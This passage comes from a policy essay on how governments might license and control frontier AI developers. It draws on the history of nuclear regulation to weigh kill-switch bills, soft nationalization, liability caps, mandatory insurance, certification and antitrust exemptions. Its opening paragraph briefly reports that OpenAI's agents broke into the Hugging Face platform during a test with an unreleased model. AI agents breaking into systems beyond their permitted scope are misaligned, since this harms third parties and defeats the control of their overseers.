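In the House, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems slowed or shut down after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur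 outside structured testing and only systems offered to other people. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. This bill, too, would need to be reintroduced in January.

### Soft nationalization

Some of these proposals would give the government a large say in a developer's decisions without making it the owner. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis used the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in federal control short of a takeover. Shareholders would keep their companies and the profits, but the government might first get early access to models, then require audits, place its own evaluators inside them and finally decide which models the companies may train.

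The practical argument for this approach is that the government doesn't have to buy a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars or persuade its engineers to become federal employees. It can add controls as models become more dangerous, and remove those that turn out to be unnecessary.

Nuclear history supports part of this argument. After companies began to own their fuel, the AEC kept much of its control through possession licenses and its enrichment plants. A government may likewise be able to control frontier AI without owning the models.

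However, the AEC had these powers by statute. Congress defined what needed a license, and an opponent could challenge a decision at a hearing or in court. Much of the present control over AI depends on voluntary agreements and on export rules that Congress did not design for approving domestic models. Officials can therefore act quickly, but they can also favor a company that pleases the president or punish one that does not. Geoffrey Hinton objects to nationalization because it would give too much power to whoever leads the government, and his objection also applies to informal control.

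Gradual control may also be too slow. The nuclear transition took 19 years, from the passage of the 1954 Act to the end of the last fuel leases in 1973. Under the SAFE AI draft, developers would have 18 months before most of the rules applied, but they release new models several times a year. The emergency powers in several of the bills would partly help, because officials could use them while the slower rules were still being developed.

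The companies have accepted the early steps partly because those steps cost them little. A business with billions in revenue can easily afford an auditor, but it could lose customers and investors if it had to limit how fast its models improve.

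## What governments could offer AI developers in exchange for accepting licensing

A government could offer companies something in return for accepting costlier limits. After 1954, the AEC could give utilities several things they could not get elsewhere, but AI developers already have substitutes for most of those things.

| What utilities received | Do AI developers need an equivalent? | Does the government control it? |
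|---|---|---|
| The right to own a reactor | No, they already own their models | Only if Congress passes a licensing law |
| Secret reactor data | Mostly no, but they could use intelligence about spies and hackers | Yes, for classified information |
| Research and subsidies for early plants | No, private investors pay | Yes, but developers can do without it |
| Low-cost fuel leases | They need chips and electricity | Partly, through export controls and permits |
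| A guaranteed buyer for plutonium | No, they have many customers | Yes, through government contracts |
| Protection from accident claims | Possibly, for catastrophes | Yes |

### Indemnity and capped liability

General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden reactor unless Congress dealt with accident claims, but AI developers have gone ahead with very little insurance. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Developers also limit some claims by contract. For example, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at twelve months of the customer's fees. These contracts do not bind third parties, so government protection would be worth most for accidents that injure third parties.

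Such accidents also raise the judgment-proof problem. A judgment-proof company cannot pay everything it owes, so it has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond its means.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that one of its models causes an accident with $500 billion in damage. A safety measure that costs $80 million a year would halve that chance. This would prevent $250 million of expected damage a year, far more than the measure costs. But the developer cannot lose more than $50 billion, so the measure reduces its own expected losses by only $25 million a year. If it considers only its own finances, it will not pay for the measure.

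The table shows how insurance and a liability cap change this result, assuming insurers charge exactly the expected loss and lower the premium when the developer adopts the measure.

| Arrangement | Victims receive | Developer's yearly saving from the measure | Worth $80 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 billion | $25 million | No |
| $20 billion of mandatory cover, no cap | $70 billion | $35 million | No |
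| $450 billion of mandatory cover, no cap | $500 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| $20 billion cap, with cover for all of it | $20 billion | $10 million | No |
| $200 billion cap, with $150 billion of mandatory cover | $200 billion | $100 million | Yes |

A low cap makes both problems worse, because the developer would have to pay more without it. A cap far above the developer's assets can help if the law also requires insurance. But if insurers cannot tell whether the developer has adopted the measure, the premium stays the same and the developer again saves at most $25 million.

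### Mandatory insurance

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a high cap on liability with mandatory insurance, modeled on nuclear law. Developers would be liable for catastrophes even if they had not been careless, and victims could not sue anyone else. Congress would set the cap well above what a developer could pay on its own. Trout thinks that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful.

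Another of his reasons for mandatory insurance is that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now for a distant and uncertain cost.

By December 2025 Trout worked for a company that insures AI, though he writes that it did not fund his research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he no longer considers developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause the industry's main problem. He tested whether they could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could and many start-ups could not, but he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. Its later target valuation of nearly $2 trillion strengthens his conclusion, at least for a $20 billion loss. A $500 billion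 accident could still bankrupt a company worth that much, because investors might abandon it just when it needed their money.

Trout gives more weight to competition and overconfidence. Developers are racing for customers, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents.

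Trout's preferred rule would apply only to the few most advanced developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of insurance, without the usual exclusions for events such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies pool the risk, probably at a higher price.

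In the example above, a $2 billion policy would increase the developer's saving from the safety measure by only $1 million a year. Trout's plan therefore depends on insurers inspecting developers and paying for safety research. The nuclear industry provides some evidence that this can work. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect plants and help set their premiums. Trout also describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body, got a utility's top executives fired by telling the utility's board and the NRC about warnings the executives had ignored. But this worked partly because the NRC could shut the plant, and Trout does not claim that insurance could replace such a regulator.

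### A federal backstop

CSIS suggests a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. One faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once, so an insurer could not rely on most of its customers avoiding losses in the same year. Each developer would bear the first layer of losses, the industry would share the second, and the government would cover losses beyond those. CSIS cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report, which shows some interest in the idea inside the companies but does not commit either to it.

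CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but delay its use until a national database of AI incidents shows which losses private insurers cannot cover. The law would also have to define in advance which failures count and who certifies them. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion of claims.

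The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think a private market for AI insurance will develop without a government backstop. CSIS replies that a backstop would cost nothing if it went unused. But like the reactor indemnity, it would be a subsidy even if nobody drew on it, and it could make companies less careful.

The effect on safety would depend heavily on whether Congress also capped liability, as it did for reactors. Suppose five developers split a $30 billion industry layer equally and owed nothing more. The developer in the example would be responsible for $6.5 billion of its own accident, including the first layer, instead of $50 billion. Its saving from the safety measure would fall from $25 million a year to about $3 million. Strict licensing would be needed to make up for the incentive lost under a cap at that level.

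### Strict and shared liability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, takes the opposite approach. Developers would be liable without proof of fault if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could recover full damages from any frontier developer that had helped build the model. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill doesn't cap damages or require developers to buy insurance.

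The bill would make it harder for a developer to escape a claim. If courts found the developer in the example negligent only half the time, it would expect to save $12.5 million a year from the safety measure. Strict liability would raise this to $25 million. But the developer could still pay victims no more than $50 billion, so most of the judgment-proof problem would remain.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes that if an AI company cannot pay all the damages it owes, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. His model is the state funds that cover the debts of failed insurers. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

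If the developer in the example had four rivals with $50 billion each, victims could receive up to $250 billion. The developer would save only $25 million a year from the safety measure, but its rivals would together save $100 million, so they would have good reason to press it to adopt the measure or even to share the cost. Friedman would normally make the responsible company exhaust its own money first, so that it could not simply pass its losses to competitors.

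One accident could bankrupt all five. Rivals would also have to judge the safety of models whose owners keep the details secret, which would be harder for them than for a licensing agency with legal access.

Neither plan offers developers anything they would want, but both would increase what developers stand to lose, which would make a cap on liability more attractive. Congress could therefore combine strict liability with a cap available only to licensed companies.

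### Legal protection for certified developers

A government could also protect developers from some lawsuits if they passed an independent safety review. The US government already does this for antiterrorism products under the SAFETY Act of 2002. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) suggests federal certification for AI and cites the Price-Anderson liability cap as a way to encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. Reactor owners, however, needed a license whether or not they wanted the cap.

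An early version of California's SB 813 offered a much clearer exchange. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyzes this version, under which private organizations approved by the state would have certified AI models. Certification would have protected companies from almost every claim for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious problems with certified self-driving software but used it anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The committee also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to attract customers.

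The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. A later version dropped the presumption too, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

The final version of California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state approve expert auditors but does not require developers to hire them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit of that model under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says that the exact meaning of this is unclear but that courts might count an audit in a developer's favor.

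This adds hardly any protection, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety practices. SB 813 is not a working example of the exchange, because developers don't have to accept anything and those that volunteer get no immunity or presumption in return. The state also has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving auditors.

Connecticut and Ohio offer somewhat better tests. From July 2027 Connecticut may license up to five organizations to verify AI systems, and verification will have a defined weight as evidence in lawsuits. Ohio's bill, which was still in committee in August 2026, would go much further by requiring a victim to have clear and convincing evidence that the company had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk.

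Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that states would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Its report was funded by Fathom, which developed the verification model and sponsored SB 813. The licensing and share-ownership rules would help, but a verifier could still lose business by being strict. A government agency that assigned verifiers to developers would address Weil's objection more directly.

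### One national rulebook

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act came close to offering developers a three-year preemption of state laws on model development in exchange for oversight. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year, undergo a review every six months, and show the auditor unredacted records. They could have been fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

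The main objection to a single federal rulebook is that states could not correct weak federal rules. Representative Lori Trahan's later plan to keep stricter state laws would answer this objection, but it would also remove much of the benefit to developers, who would have to follow both the federal rules and the stricter state ones. A single rulebook is also a weaker inducement while developers can meet existing state laws fairly easily, though it would become a stronger one if more states passed conflicting rules.

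### Electricity, contracts and security

Developers need electricity and data centers, and the government can provide land and faster permits. In January 2025 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to offer federal sites to companies that would bring their own power, meet security standards and cooperate with government testing of their models. President Donald Trump revoked the order that July and told agencies to speed up permits for large data centers without requiring model testing. Developers would have little reason to accept licensing in exchange for help they can get without it. The federal government also does not control many of the local permits and grid connections, and residents may object to a deal that raises their electricity bills.

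Government contracts are a weaker inducement than the AEC's plutonium purchases were. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts of up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even the full $200 million is less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. A government that refuses to buy unlicensed models also loses the use of them. A 2024 California bill would have barred state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had set standards for them. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it would have delayed existing projects and made them more expensive.

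Security help would be more useful, because developers face foreign spies but have no intelligence service. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a center for sharing information about AI security threats. In return, the government could require developers to report their own incidents. CSIS suggests a voluntary database like the one for aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year to that system because it removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. For severe incidents, CSIS would make reporting compulsory but shield the reports from lawsuits and public-records requests, which might make it hard for victims to learn what had happened.

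The government would also find it hard to withhold security help from a developer that refused a license. If the government knew a foreign spy was stealing a powerful model, staying silent would endanger the country as well as the developer.

### Permission to coordinate

Governments could offer developers an explicit antitrust exemption for safety agreements. A company that slows down alone can lose customers to its rivals, so even developers that want more time for safety have a reason to keep going. Antitrust law may deter them from agreeing to slow down together. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements, but he suggests an exemption to remove any doubt. Developers could then agree on safety practices and outside audits.

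An antitrust exemption is one of the better inducements because developers cannot grant it to themselves. The Justice Department can say that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, but only Congress can fully protect the companies from private lawsuits. The 1954 Act gave utilities no such exemption and required antitrust review of most commercial licenses.

An agreement to delay new models could also protect the largest companies from competition. A regulator could reduce this risk by approving each agreement, publishing it and setting an end date. It would also need to stop companies from using safety talks to discuss prices or customers.

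### Would developers accept the exchange?

Developers have asked for some federal rules but have been less willing to let a regulator stop a release. OpenAI's proposal for CAISI testing included no power to block a model, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although Dario Amodei later supported letting a regulator block models. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met Trump in late September and endorsed a federal approach that favored self-regulation over government oversight.

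The early history of SB 813 is also discouraging. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill even though certification was then voluntary and came with near-total immunity. The Chamber of Commerce objected to vague standards and to having the attorney general as regulator, and TechNet preferred established standards bodies. However, these groups represent many companies besides frontier developers, and their objections concerned the design of the system more than the immunity.

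The incentives governments can offer might persuade developers to accept testing, audits and incident reports. It would be harder to persuade them to accept a license that could block a release, because a long delay would immediately cost them revenue, while a liability cap would help them only if an accident happened, which their managers may not expect.

Congress can require a license without the developers' consent, but it could use the inducements to reduce their opposition. The inducements would be more valuable if Congress first imposed strict liability without a cap. It could then cap liability for licensed companies in return for insurance and safety reviews.
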